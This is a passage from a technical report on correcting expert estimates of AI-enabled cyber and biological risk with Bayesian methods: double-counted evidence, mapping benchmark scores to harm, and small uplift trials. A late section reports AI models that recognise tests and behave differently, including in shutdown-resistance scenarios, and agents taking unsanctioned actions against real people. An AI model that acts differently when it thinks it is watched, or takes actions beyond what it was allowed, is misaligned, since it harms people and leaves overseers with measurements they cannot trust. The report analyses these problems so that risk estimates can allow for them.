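Timing errors could still justify correcting estimates of harm if the same experts tended to make related errors about harm. To estimate how the errors are related, an analyst would need people with resolved forecasts of both timing and harm. Without them, even the direction of the correction is unclear. Experts who underestimate how fast AI improves may also underestimate what criminals can do with it. But when they imagined an AI system that could beat virologists on a test, they may have pictured the much more capable systems they expected in the 2030s. If a system passes the test years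 earlier without those other abilities, their estimate of harm may be too high. Analysts can use the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament to compare forecasters' short-term accuracy with their beliefs about long-term risk, but even if the accurate forecasters were less worried, that would not show that they are right about the risk.

The timing record therefore gives no good reason to multiply estimates of harm by a correction factor. The case for widening the ranges around those estimates is better, because experts are often overconfident when they get little feedback. Mosleh and Feldman's ranges for probabilities are a possible starting point, but they come from other fields, and the analyst should check how the wider range changes after an update.

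Analysts can build a more relevant record of experts' accuracy for cyber risk because attacks are frequent. Experts could estimate next quarter's number of ransomware victims, or the success rate in a staged attack before it takes place, and analysts could check the estimates within months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel that repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public about AI's capabilities and broader effects. Estimates of catastrophic harm will remain the hardest to correct because such harm is so rare.

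## Evidence the experts had already seen

The updates so far treated every observation as new to the expert. In AI risk that assumption is often doubtful, because experts read about the few public incidents and test results before they give their estimates. An analyst who then updates the experts' estimates with the same material counts it twice.

Let E₁ be the evidence the experts knew and E₂ the evidence that arrived later. The correct posterior is

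p(θ | E₁, E₂) ∝ p(θ | E₁) × p(E₂ | θ, E₁)

where the first factor is the elicited prior. An analyst who multiplies this prior by the likelihood of the whole record gets

p(θ) × p(E₁ | θ)² × p(E₂ | θ, E₁)

so the old evidence is squared. *On econometric inference and multiple use of the same data* (2015) concludes that Bayesian theory cannot justify this. After the first update the data are known and fixed, so a correct second update would change nothing.

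Suppose an expert with no other knowledge has seen one event in five system-years. Starting from the Jeffreys prior, the expert's distribution is gamma(1.5, 5), with a mean of 0.30 events per system-year. Its relative spread, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 1/√1.5, or 0.82. If an analyst then finds the same event in a database and counts it and the five system-years again, the distribution becomes gamma(2.5, 10), with a mean of 0.25 and a relative spread of 0.63. The 90% credible interval narrows from 0.035–0.78 to 0.057–0.55 without any new evidence.

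Partial overlap is harder to notice. If the database covers eight years with three events, and the expert already knew about the first five years, only the last three years and their two events are new. The correct posterior is gamma(3.5, 8), with a mean of 0.44. Adding all eight years gives gamma(4.5, 13), with a mean of 0.35, because it counts the quiet early years twice and so understates the recent rise.

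Using data twice is not always an error. *Comment* (2008), a discussion of how to check hierarchical models, criticizes the loose use of the phrase "double use of the data", for example to describe computing a posterior and then finding its peak. The error is multiplying by the same likelihood a second time. Empirical Bayes does this in a milder way when it estimates a prior from the same plants whose estimates it then updates.

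### How old evidence gets back in

Murray and colleagues give their experts base rates, incident reports and similar historical cases before asking for estimates. This probably improves each expert's estimates, but nobody can later use those incident reports to update them without counting the same evidence twice.

When several experts agree, an analyst may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with two experts who each see a coin flip and raise their probability of some event from 50% to 2/3. The combined probability should be 80% if they saw different flips, but should stay at 2/3 if they saw the same one. The experts' reports are the same in both cases, so the analyst can't tell from them alone which probability is right.

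The same mistake is easy to make with gamma priors. *Elicitation of Weibull priors* (2010) treats an expert's opinion as an imaginary data sample and combines independent experts by adding their samples. If three experts all know of the same event in the same five years, adding their samples counts it as three events in 15 years. The relative spread then falls to 0.53 when it should stay at 0.82.

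Experts may also share a starting point. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) gives a rule for N well-calibrated experts with independent evidence:

combined log-odds = sum of the experts' log-odds − (N − 1) × log-odds of the shared prior

According to the paper, analysts often leave out the last term. Suppose three experts start from a base rate of 1%, and each raises it to 2% on separate evidence. The rule gives a combined estimate of 7.7%. An analyst who leaves out the last term counts the low base rate three times and gets about 1 in 118,000.

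Murray and colleagues' simulation mostly avoids this problem. It draws one expert at a time, so nine experts who agree produce a distribution as wide as a single expert's. However, it gives too little weight to knowledge that only one expert holds, a general weakness of averages that *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) describes. Agreement among their five simulated experts is weak evidence that an answer is right, because one language model simulates all five.

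Reviewers can share evidence too. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave similar medians. Their agreement suggests that the reasoning has no obvious flaw, but they were all responding to the same report, so their answers are far from eleven independent estimates. Righetti makes a similar distinction elsewhere, describing survey answers on death tolls as "a validation rather than an independent form of evidence".

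Finally, an analyst can count the same result more than once because it appears in several sources. Suppose an AI model completes an attack step in 12 of 20 runs, and the result appears on a benchmark's website, in the system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model) and in a news story. With a beta(2, 2) prior, counting the result once gives a posterior with a mean of 58% and a standard deviation of 9.9 percentage points. Counting it three times moves the mean only to 59% but cuts the standard deviation to 6.1 points. An analyst who looked only at the mean would miss the error, but the posterior would have the weight of 64 attempts instead of 24, so later evidence would change it much less. Duplicate reports in incident databases cause the same problem.

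Different tests can also overlap. Murray and colleagues' simulated experts gave uplift estimates within 3.6 percentage points of each other whether they used Cybench or BountyBench, two cybersecurity benchmarks. The team reasonably treats this as a check of consistency. But both benchmarks measure much the same skills, so it would be wrong to enter their scores as independent evidence about real attacks.

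### Keeping old evidence out

The easiest remedy is a dated evidence log. For every node, the analyst records what the experts received, which other sources they say they used and when they gave their last answer. The analyst then includes in the likelihood only evidence from after that last answer. An earlier attack that becomes public later can also count as new if none of the experts knew about it privately.

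A log can't list everything that shaped an expert's opinion. The cut-off may also be unclear, since Murray and colleagues' experts answered in two rounds, at times they chose, and one risk model could take up to a month of part-time work. For a simulated expert, the cut-off is no earlier than the end of the language model's training data, and anything in the prompt also counts as evidence already seen. The log excludes most of the existing record, which is a drawback when data are scarce, but that record already influences the estimates through the prior.

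Another option is to ask experts for their estimates before they see a result. This works well for planned evaluations and uplift studies, but not for incidents everyone has already read about. If a study is slow, the experts' answers may also concern an outdated AI system by the time it ends.

Analysts can also ask experts how they would respond to imaginary results and work out the prior from their answers. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) traces the use of such samples to Winkler's comparison of ways to elicit beta priors, a study from 1967. Suppose an expert puts an attack step's success rate at 20% and would raise this to 30% after seeing six successes in ten attempts. With n for the weight of the prior in attempts,

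(0.2n + 6) / (n + 10) = 0.3

so n is 30 and the prior is beta(6, 24). The analyst now knows how much evidence the expert's opinion is worth, and can ask whether the expert really has that much. *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (2016) recommends including imaginary data that would surprise the expert.

In *Priors from Envisioned Posterior Judgments*, Ouyang, Eng and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a trial of an exercise program for stroke patients. Before seeing any outcomes, ten clinicians estimated how much patients' six-minute walking distance would change over a year under usual care. They answered for 16 scenarios, one without data and 15 with imaginary results from 10, 30 or 100 patients. A computer then found the normal prior whose updates came closest to each clinician's answers.

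The typical gap between the answers and the fitted updates ranged from 1.2 to 21.7 meters across clinicians. One clinician had apparently misunderstood the task. After written feedback, seven clinicians submitted revised answers, and most of the large gaps shrank to less than 4 meters. The improvement partly reflects coaching, because the feedback had explained that a consistent answer lies between the clinician's first estimate and the data. Ouyang and colleagues call most of the changes in the priors modest, but one clinician's standard deviation fell from 15.2 to 7.4 meters, which gives that prior the weight of four times as much data. The most consistent clinician's prior ended up with a standard deviation of zero, so no amount of data could change it.

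*Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of the field, explains that some methods allow for inconsistent answers by treating them as noisy. The workload remains a problem, because SaferAI's experts already made 50 estimates each, and 16 scenarios for every estimate would raise this to 800.

### Discounting evidence that can't be separated

Sometimes the analyst knows that a record overlaps with the expert's knowledge but not where. A power-discounted likelihood is a compromise:

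posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^a, with a between 0 and 1

For a gamma prior, this means adding a × x events and a × t years. The record has no effect if a is 0 and counts in full if a is 1. In the eight-year example, three of the eight years were new, so a natural choice is a = 3/8.

| Treatment of the record | Posterior | Mean | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three new years only (correct) | gamma(3.5, 8) | 0.44 | 0.53 |
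| All eight years in full | gamma(4.5, 13) | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| All eight years with a = 3/8 | gamma(2.625, 8) | 0.33 | 0.62 |

Discounting removes the false confidence but leaves the mean too low, because it reduces the weight of all eight years equally even though events were more frequent in the new years. It is therefore a last resort for when the analyst can't remove the known events one by one.

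Choosing the power is also largely a matter of judgment. Statisticians developed the method to borrow data from earlier studies whose conditions differed from the current one. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the best power for that purpose:

a = d / (2 × N₀ × D + d)

where d is the number of unknown parameters, N₀ the size of the old data set and D the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new conditions. Suppose an older AI model succeeds in 30% of runs and a newer one in 50%. D is then 0.082, so even 100 runs of the older model are worth only about six runs of the newer one.

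This formula is useful for data on outdated models, but it gives the wrong answer for double counting. A repeated record comes from the same conditions as the original, so D is 0 and the formula gives it full weight. Reznik assumes that the old and new data are independent, and repeated evidence violates that assumption. Estimating the power from the data has the same flaw, since a copy always agrees with its original. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and Held, 2022) also shows that the estimated power does not settle at 1 even when two large, independent data sets agree.

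When experts have seen some of the same evidence, the analyst can model their errors as correlated. If N equally good experts have errors with a pairwise correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as that of N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent experts. At a correlation of 0.8, the average of nine experts is as precise as that of about 1.2 independent ones. Estimating the correlations requires a track record, and nine experts have 36 pairwise correlations to estimate. Discussion raises the correlations further. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) models experts who see some of each other's forecasts before they report. If all of them see every forecast and combine them correctly, they will all report the same number, and the analyst should count it once. Panels that discuss their answers should therefore keep the estimates made before the discussion.

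An analyst can't tell from the forecasts alone which experts had seen which evidence. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025) models each piece of information as known to a particular subset of the experts, and nine experts have 511 such subsets. It proposes asking the experts further questions. Written reasons can also help, and *Tell Me Why* (2025) compares their value with that of bare forecasts when information overlaps. Extremizing, a common technique, pushes the average forecast further from the starting point on the assumption that experts hold different evidence, so an analyst should not use it when every expert's reasons cite the same three incidents.

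### Which AI evidence is new

A publication date doesn't settle whether evidence is new. The table applies the cut-off to estimates like SaferAI's and Righetti's.

| Evidence | Already in the estimate? | Proper use |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports given to the experts | Yes | None in the update |
| A new AI system's benchmark score | The experts answered for that score in advance | Selects an estimate but doesn't revise it |
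| An uplift study published after the last answers | No | Update |
| An older attack that becomes public later | Usually not | Update, allowing for how it came to light |
| Bioterrorism cases from 1993 to 2024 | Yes, in Righetti's rate of attempts | None in the update |

Righetti's model already draws on the long absence of engineered epidemics, which looks like strong evidence that the risk is low. The model multiplies the number of people who could make a virus by the share who would try each year and the chance that an attack causes an epidemic. Righetti based the share who would try partly on past attempts to obtain biological weapons. Among people with science or engineering degrees, about two cases in 30 years seemed comparable, so the low rate of attempts largely reflects the quiet history. An analyst who multiplied the resulting epidemic rate λ by e^(−30λ), the probability of 30 years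 without an epidemic, would count much of that history twice.

In principle, the analyst could use only the part of the absence of epidemics that the prior does not yet reflect. Given the record of attempts, the absence is mainly evidence about the chance that an attempt succeeds. But Righetti counted the two cases because those people might have switched to an epidemic virus, not because they had tried to make one, so the cases provide little evidence about that chance. Righetti's discussion of operational success already draws on the failures of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons. The absence is evidence that there were not many secret attempts that were likely to succeed, but it is much weaker than 30 years of independent evidence would be.

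Starting from a prior that excludes this history is difficult too. Righetti also compares epidemic terrorism with mass shootings, serial killings and attempts to assassinate US presidents. The records of those crimes are separate from this history, but Righetti's judgment that epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer than any of them is presumably based partly on the fact that it has never happened.

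Murray and colleagues note that the recent lack of biological attacks sets an upper bound on the risk, which is a sound check on a model built without that history. Thirty years without an attack rule out rates above about 10% per year with 95% confidence. The top of Righetti's range for the risk without advanced AI is 1.4% per year, far below that bound. Years without an attack after 2024 are new evidence, but they are weak evidence about how much more capable AI would affect the risk, which Righetti's model is meant to estimate.

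## From evaluation scores to probabilities of harm

Evaluation results are the most plentiful new evidence about AI systems, but they measure performance on tests, not how often real events occur. If an AI system solves 32 of 40 tasks in a hacking test, an analyst can't simply add 32 successes and 8 failures to the prior for a step in a real attack. The analyst first needs a likelihood that links the test score to the real success rate, which requires an explicit assumption about how the test relates to the real world. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* concludes that no standard method exists for turning evaluation results into probabilities.

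### A link in three parts

A test score depends on an AI system's capability, success in a real attack depends on the same capability, and harm depends on that success. A simple version of this chain uses log-odds, with logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)):

1. **Score given capability:** x ~ Binomial(n, q), with logit(q) = c + ε and ε ~ Normal(0, τ)
2. **Real success given capability:** logit(p) = c − g
3. **Harm given real success:** expected harm = attempts × p × probability of the remaining steps × damage

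Here c is the capability, x is the number of test tasks solved out of n, q is the success rate in the test, and p is the success rate in real attacks. The constant g is how much harder, on average, real attacks are than the test. The error term ε is the part of test performance that doesn't carry over to real attacks, and τ is its standard deviation. With τ = 1, the odds of real success inferred from the test are typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7, and with τ = 2 by a factor of about 7.

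Suppose the prior for p has a median of 20% and a 90% range of 5% to 56%, which corresponds to a standard deviation s of 1 in log-odds. Suppose also that g is 1, so that a score of 80% suggests a real success rate of about 60%. If all the distributions are roughly normal in log-odds, the weight on the test result is

weight = s² / (s² + τ² + 1/x + 1/(n − x))

where the last two terms are the sampling error. The table shows the update after 32 successes in 40 tasks.

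| Gap between test and world (τ) | Weight on the test | Updated median of p | 90% credible interval | Expected harm compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 54% | 39% to 68% | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 46% | 36% | 15% to 65% | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 19% | 26% | 7% to 61% | 1.2 times |

With τ = 2, the 40 test tasks give about as much information as one or two observed real attempts. A longer test hardly helps, because it reduces only the sampling error. If the system solved 3,200 of 4,000 tasks instead, the median would rise from 26.1% to 26.3%.

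The calculation assumes that the prior describes p, the node in the risk model. If the prior described capability instead, and the error came from obstacles that affect only real attacks, the estimate would move as far as it does with τ = 0, but its range would be wider. Analysts therefore need to know whether their experts estimated p or capability.

Measuring τ would require several AI systems with both a known test score and a known real success rate, for example from staged attacks on realistic company networks. Without such data, experts have to estimate τ too, and they don't agree on it. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) notes that AI experts disagree substantially about how far benchmarks are from real tasks.

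The last column of the table assumes that nothing else in the risk model changes. Murray and colleagues point out that a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers, which their models don't capture. The models also leave out new defenses and assume that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest that later versions could include the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. If only half of the attackers had such access, a 60% increase in harm would shrink to 30%.

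### How SaferAI maps benchmarks to nodes

Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate a node's value directly from a benchmark result, instead of building the link from parts. They considered about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two, each with 40 tasks. They often rejected the others because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI system for scoring. Cybench contains hacking competition problems, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench contains real software flaws from programs that pay people for reporting them. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the team combined four rankings made with a language model and asked a security expert to check part of the result.

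About five tasks from each benchmark set the difficulty levels in the experts' questions. For each task, the experts assumed that it was the hardest one an AI system could solve, and the team encouraged them to think about what else such a system could do. The table shows the most likely values from the simulated experts for the small-company ransomware model.

| Node | Benchmark | Reason for the choice | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every task |
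|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | BountyBench | Tasks exploit internet-facing software | 66% | 77% |
| Execution | BountyBench | Tasks use a realistic hacking environment | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege escalation | BountyBench | Some tasks require it | 76% | 82% |
| Lateral movement | Cybench | A few tasks involve several servers | 70% | 71% |
| Encryption | Cybench | Some tasks involve cryptography | 82% | 84% |
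| Payment of the ransom | Cybench | Strong encryption may affect negotiations | 34% | 30% |

The best systems at the time solved 12.5% of BountyBench and 55% of Cybench. Increasing the BountyBench score from 12.5% to 100% raises the most likely value for initial access by about ten percentage points, but the 90% range hardly narrows, from 18–93% to 25–92%. These ranges include the experts' doubts about what the test means, so they cover part of what τ represents. But nobody can tell how much of the width comes from those doubts and how much from other uncertainties, such as how well companies defend themselves.

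Some of the mappings are weak. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark fits ransom negotiations well and that the size of a ransom may have little to do with either. They also had no suitable benchmark for social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving attackers access.

The question put to the experts also differs slightly from the model's input. Murray and colleagues told the experts that an AI system "can solve" a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten, but the model's input is the hardest task that the system completes in a single run. Starting from a flat prior, one success in one run gives only a 19% chance that the true success rate is above 90%. Raising that chance to 90% would take 21 successes in a row. The model may therefore select a value meant for a more reliable system than the one tested.

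### Why selecting a value is not learning

Before a test, the distribution of a node's value v is an average over the possible benchmark levels b:

p(v) = Σ p(v | b) × P(b)

Once the benchmark level b is known, the modeler keeps only the matching term, p(v | b). This is valid and gives the expert's belief about v at that level, but it can't show whether the expert's link between b and v is right. To test that link, the modeler needs a likelihood for real or staged outcomes at a known benchmark level.

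For example, an expert gives an attack step success rates of 50%, 60% and 75% at three levels of AI capability, and the middle estimate is a beta(6, 4) distribution. A security team then stages ten attacks with an AI system at the middle level, and two succeed. The posterior is beta(8, 12), with a mean of 40%. If the analyst revises only this level, the estimates become 50%, 40% and 75%, which implies that attackers succeed less often with a middle-level AI than with the least capable one. If the expert made the same error at every level, the analyst can apply the same shift in log-odds to all three estimates, which gives 31%, 40% and 57%. The levels probably share only part of the error, and a hierarchical model could estimate how much.

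SaferAI's network can't make such revisions by itself. Murray and colleagues designed it to calculate the overall probability of a successful attack, and they describe it as unsuitable for arbitrary inference, such as calculating the chance of success at one step given success at another.

### Checking conditional forecasts for coherence

The Forecasting Research Institute went further and asked its experts how a test result would change their estimates of epidemic risk. The median expert put the risk of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test in early 2026.

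If one person gave both numbers, they would limit how likely that person could have thought the test result was. With E for the epidemic and T for the test result,

P(E) = P(E | T) × P(T) + P(E | not T) × P(not T)

The last term can't be negative, so P(T) is at most 0.3/1.5, or 20%. It equals 20% only if an epidemic can't happen without the test result. If the risk without that result is 0.2%, P(T) is 7.7%. Someone who accepts the 1.5% estimate and gives the test result a 50% chance has to put the overall risk at 0.75% or more.

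Medians across several people don't always satisfy this rule, because each median can come from a different person. The three made-up experts below all give coherent estimates.

| | Chance of the test result | Risk with it | Risk without it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.30% |
| Expert 2 | 10% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.24% |
| Expert 3 | 50% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 1.10% |
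| Median | 50% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.30% |

The medians match the two published figures, but the median chance of the test result is 50%, far above the 20% limit for a single person. The medians also exaggerate the effect of the test result. The ratio between the two that match the published figures is 5, while the experts' own ratios are 1.7, 6.3 and 1.8. An analyst who wants to use the fivefold increase should therefore check each expert's answers separately and ask those whose answers are incoherent to revise them.

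A second condition in the study, strong performance on long questions about biological threats, has probably also been met. Even if its conditional risk were also 1.5%, the baseline shouldn't be multiplied by 5 twice, because the same general progress in AI makes both conditions more likely. An expert who imagines an AI system that beats virologists on one test already assumes that it probably does well on the other, so the 1.5% already includes most of the second effect. Treating such conditions as independent would give a risk of 7.5% after two and more than 100% after four. In any one expert's estimates, the risk given both results can't exceed the risk given the first, divided by the chance of the second given the first. If that chance is 80%, the limit is 1.5%/0.8, or about 1.9%.

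The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, slightly lower than the risk given for the virology test. This is surprising because someone who can make a virus is much closer to causing an epidemic than someone who can answer questions about it. The experts may have taken the test result as a sign of broader abilities, or the difference may again come from comparing medians. The 1.25% fell to 0.4% with safeguards against misuse of AI systems and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. These experts therefore think the harm from a given level of skill depends heavily on other protections.

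In a later survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that an outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of a laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift in skill. If the relationship were a power law, a twofold uplift would make an outbreak about 1.35 times as likely. Multiplying the risk by the measured uplift would assume a much stronger effect than these forecasters did.

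### Two proposals for networks that learn

Two papers from 2026 propose networks that would update their probabilities as evidence arrives. One of them, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, treats each expert estimate as a hypothetical data set, which gives the prior an effective sample size that depends on the expert's confidence. If an expert thinks that 30% of employees would open a phishing email written by AI, and the estimate gets the weight of 20 observations, the prior is beta(6, 14). If 15 of 30 employees then open such an email in a test, the estimate rises to 42%. Weighting by confidence would give overconfident experts too much influence. Basing the weight on an expert's track record, where one exists, would be safer.

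The paper suggests updating with field data using algorithms such as expectation maximization, which can handle incomplete records. Expectation maximization fills in the missing values using the current estimates, calculates new estimates from the completed records, and repeats this until the estimates stop changing. But it can't recover information that the records don't contain. Suppose employees opened 40 of 100 emails, and nobody knows which emails AI wrote. The analyst starts by estimating that AI wrote half of the emails, and that employees open 60% of AI-written emails and 20% of the others. The algorithm then attributes 30 of the opened emails to AI and 10 to people, which reproduces the starting estimates. Many other splits would fit the total of 40 equally well. The algorithm also returns only one best value for each probability, so the analyst has to work out the uncertainty separately.

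The paper illustrates the approach with a small phishing network, in which factors such as the quality of AI-written text and email filters affect whether an employee opens a malicious email. It doesn't test the network against real outcomes, but it proposes checking whether such networks, given the earlier data, would have predicted later incidents. One candidate for this check is a 2025 espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

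In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a program that monitors an AI system after release. It keeps probability distributions over three hidden risk states, one each for the system's data, hardware and model. At every step, the program predicts the system's next action, measures how surprising the actual action is, and updates the distributions. It then allows for changes in the risk states before the next step, so it never treats old evidence as fully current. This allowance, which fixed priors lack, is useful for AI systems that change after release.

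The only test of CENTRY is a worked example with invented numbers. In the example, an assistant that gives doctors information about medicines answers a question about two drugs confidently and without a source. CENTRY had given this kind of answer a probability of 4%, so the surprise is −ln(0.04), or 3.2, which is above the alarm threshold of 2.5. The risk state for the data then has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so its rating, the probability that the state is above zero, is 97.7%. CENTRY then requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer, and predicts that the rating will fall to about 2%.

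Banerjee and Raju chose the 4%, the posterior and the effect of the intervention for illustration, so the example shows how the steps fit together but not whether the program works. To convert the rating into a probability of harm, an analyst would still need data on how often systems with a given rating cause harm. The paper proves 28 theorems, but its main guarantee on staying within a risk limit assumes that the program's probabilities of exceeding the limit are already well calibrated. As a first experiment, Banerjee and Raju sensibly suggest damaging one component on purpose, for example by degrading the data, and checking whether only that component's rating rises.

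### Weak elicitation, leaked tasks and perfect scores

Ho and Berg reviewed how eight AI companies tested for biological risk. They argue that a low score is good evidence of little added risk, but a high score is ambiguous because the tests leave out laboratory skills and access to equipment. In one test, AI systems have to find errors that the test's makers inserted into published laboratory protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct version.

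A low test score can change the estimated probability that an AI system has a dangerous capability much more than a high score can. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. Of the systems that could help, 95% would score high on a test, but so would 60% of those that couldn't. By Bayes' theorem, a high score then raises the probability only to 28%, while a low score reduces it to 3%.

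The low score is this informative only if testers get the best possible performance out of the system, a process evaluators call elicitation. Poor prompts or missing tools can make a capable system look weak. If 30%, rather than 5%, of the systems that could help scored low, a low score would reduce the probability only to 16%. Ho and Berg found that companies often don't report how they elicited performance or whether their efforts were sufficient. An analyst should therefore give a low score less weight when the report omits this information.

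Contamination has the opposite effect. If test tasks or their solutions were in the training data, a system may reproduce answers it couldn't have worked out. Suppose 10 of the 40 tasks in the earlier hacking test had leaked and the system solved all of them. Its score was 80% overall, but it solved only 22 of the other 30 tasks, or 73%. Removing the leaked tasks corrects the error if the analyst knows which ones they are. Otherwise, the analyst should expect a positive ε and allow for a larger τ.

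Benchmarks also stop being informative when AI systems solve nearly every task. Murray and colleagues chose Cybench partly because the best systems were still far from a perfect score. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved 100% of its tasks, according to Failure First's analysis of the model's system card. With 40 successes in 40 tasks, an analyst can rule out success rates below about 93% with 95% confidence, but can't distinguish between 97% and 99.9%. Similarly, a record without events only sets an upper limit on the event rate. SaferAI's models have no level above a perfect score, so they would assign the same risk to all later systems, however capable. Modelers can add a harder benchmark, but then they need new expert estimates for its tasks.

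### When an AI system suspects a test

AI systems sometimes recognize that they are in a test, and may behave differently as a result. This matters most for estimates of what an AI system tends to do, such as how often it attacks someone without permission. Let w be the share of runs in which a system suspects a test, and let a be the rate of harmful behavior. If suspicion has the same effect in tests and in real use, then

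rate in tests − rate in real use = (w in tests − w in real use) × (a with suspicion − a without suspicion)

Suppose a system behaves harmfully in 4% of test runs and suspects a test in 60% of them. If it never misbehaves when suspicious, and is never suspicious in real use, its rate of harmful behavior in real use is 4%/0.4, or 10%. Under the same assumptions, if 200 test runs produce no harmful behavior, only the 80 without suspicion count as exposure. The highest rate compatible with these results at 95% confidence then rises from 1.5% to 3.7%.

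Counting suspicious runs is difficult because an AI system may not mention its suspicion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that its Mythos Preview model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioral tests. At that rate, 142 of 200 runs would still be informative. But the share was much higher in some of the most important scenarios, such as those about resisting shutdown. If it reached 90% there, only 20 of 200 runs would be informative, and a clean record would be compatible with a rate of up to 14%.

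Comparing AI models is difficult for the same reason. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation in July 2026 in which AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off some of their safety filters. Suppose evaluators replayed this scenario with an older and a newer model, and the newer one attacked less often but said more often that it was being tested.

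The lower attack rate could mean that the newer model behaves better, recognizes tests better, or both. If the rate fell only because the model more often suspected it was being tested, an analyst who updates on that rate will underestimate the risk in real use. Comparing attack rates in runs with and without stated suspicion would help but wouldn't settle the question, because some suspicion goes unstated and the more suspicious runs may differ in other ways.

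Suspicion can also make a system behave worse. In four other incidents, Anthropic found that Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A system that believes its targets are simulated may attack more freely than it would in real use, so a test could overestimate the risk. Evaluators could check this by repeating a test and telling the system that its target is real. If the warning made no difference, that would be some evidence against this explanation, although the system might not have believed the warning. An analyst who doesn't know the direction of the effect should widen τ instead of moving the estimate up or down.

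Evaluators can also try to make tests indistinguishable from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test setup whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real ones. Under the formula above, suspicion can be common as long as it is equally common in both settings. Evaluators should therefore measure how often AI systems suspect they are being tested, both in evaluations and in real use.

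## Learning from small and null uplift studies

Uplift studies directly measure what people achieve with and without AI, so they avoid much of the guesswork in interpreting test scores. But each data point requires a participant, so the studies are small, and many find no significant difference between the groups. The analyst then has to decide how much such a result should change an expert's estimate.

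### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of this kind ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 77 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet and AI, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus. The AI group could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who scored the results didn't know who had used AI. The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks.

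| Outcome | Success with AI | Success without AI | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 1.02 to 1.63 |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

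The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome and better on four of the five individual tasks. The difference in cell culture was significant only after the team left out 25 people who had missed too many sessions. That result deserves less trust than the one for all participants, because AI may have affected who kept coming. The team also did not adjust for making several comparisons.

The pooled estimate comes from a hierarchical model that Hong and colleagues fitted after seeing the results. The model gives an 86% chance that AI helps with a typical task. It estimates that AI makes success at the whole sequence of three core tasks 1.32 times as likely (0.69 to 2.35). Applying the ratio of 1.42 to each task separately would give 2.9 instead. The model's estimate is presumably lower because people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others, and because AI didn't help equally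 with all of them.

### Updating an estimate of uplift

This trial is unusual because the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict its results before they were known. Their median forecasts were 12% success without AI and 27% with it, a ratio of 2.25. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, a ratio of 2.1. A prior for the risk ratio with a median of 2 and a 90% range of 1 to 4 is therefore a realistic example.

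Ratios are easiest to update on a log scale, where both the prior and the trial's result are roughly normal. The prior has a mean of ln 2, or 0.69, and a standard deviation of ln 2/1.645, or 0.42. The trial's estimate is ln 0.79, or −0.24. Its standard error follows from the width of the 95% interval:

(ln 2.62 − ln 0.24) / (2 × 1.96) = 0.61

The posterior mean is an average of the two estimates, weighted by the inverse of their variances:

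weight on the trial = 0.42² / (0.42² + 0.61²) = 32%

posterior mean = 0.68 × 0.69 + 0.32 × (−0.24) = 0.39

Converting back from logarithms gives a median of about 1.5, down from 2, with a 90% credible interval of 0.8 to 2.6. The normal curve is only an approximation with nine successes in total, but calculating from the raw counts also gives about 1.5. The next table shows the same update with a wider and a narrower prior.

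| 90% range of the prior (median 2) | Weight on the trial | Updated median | 90% credible interval | Chance that AI at least doubles success |
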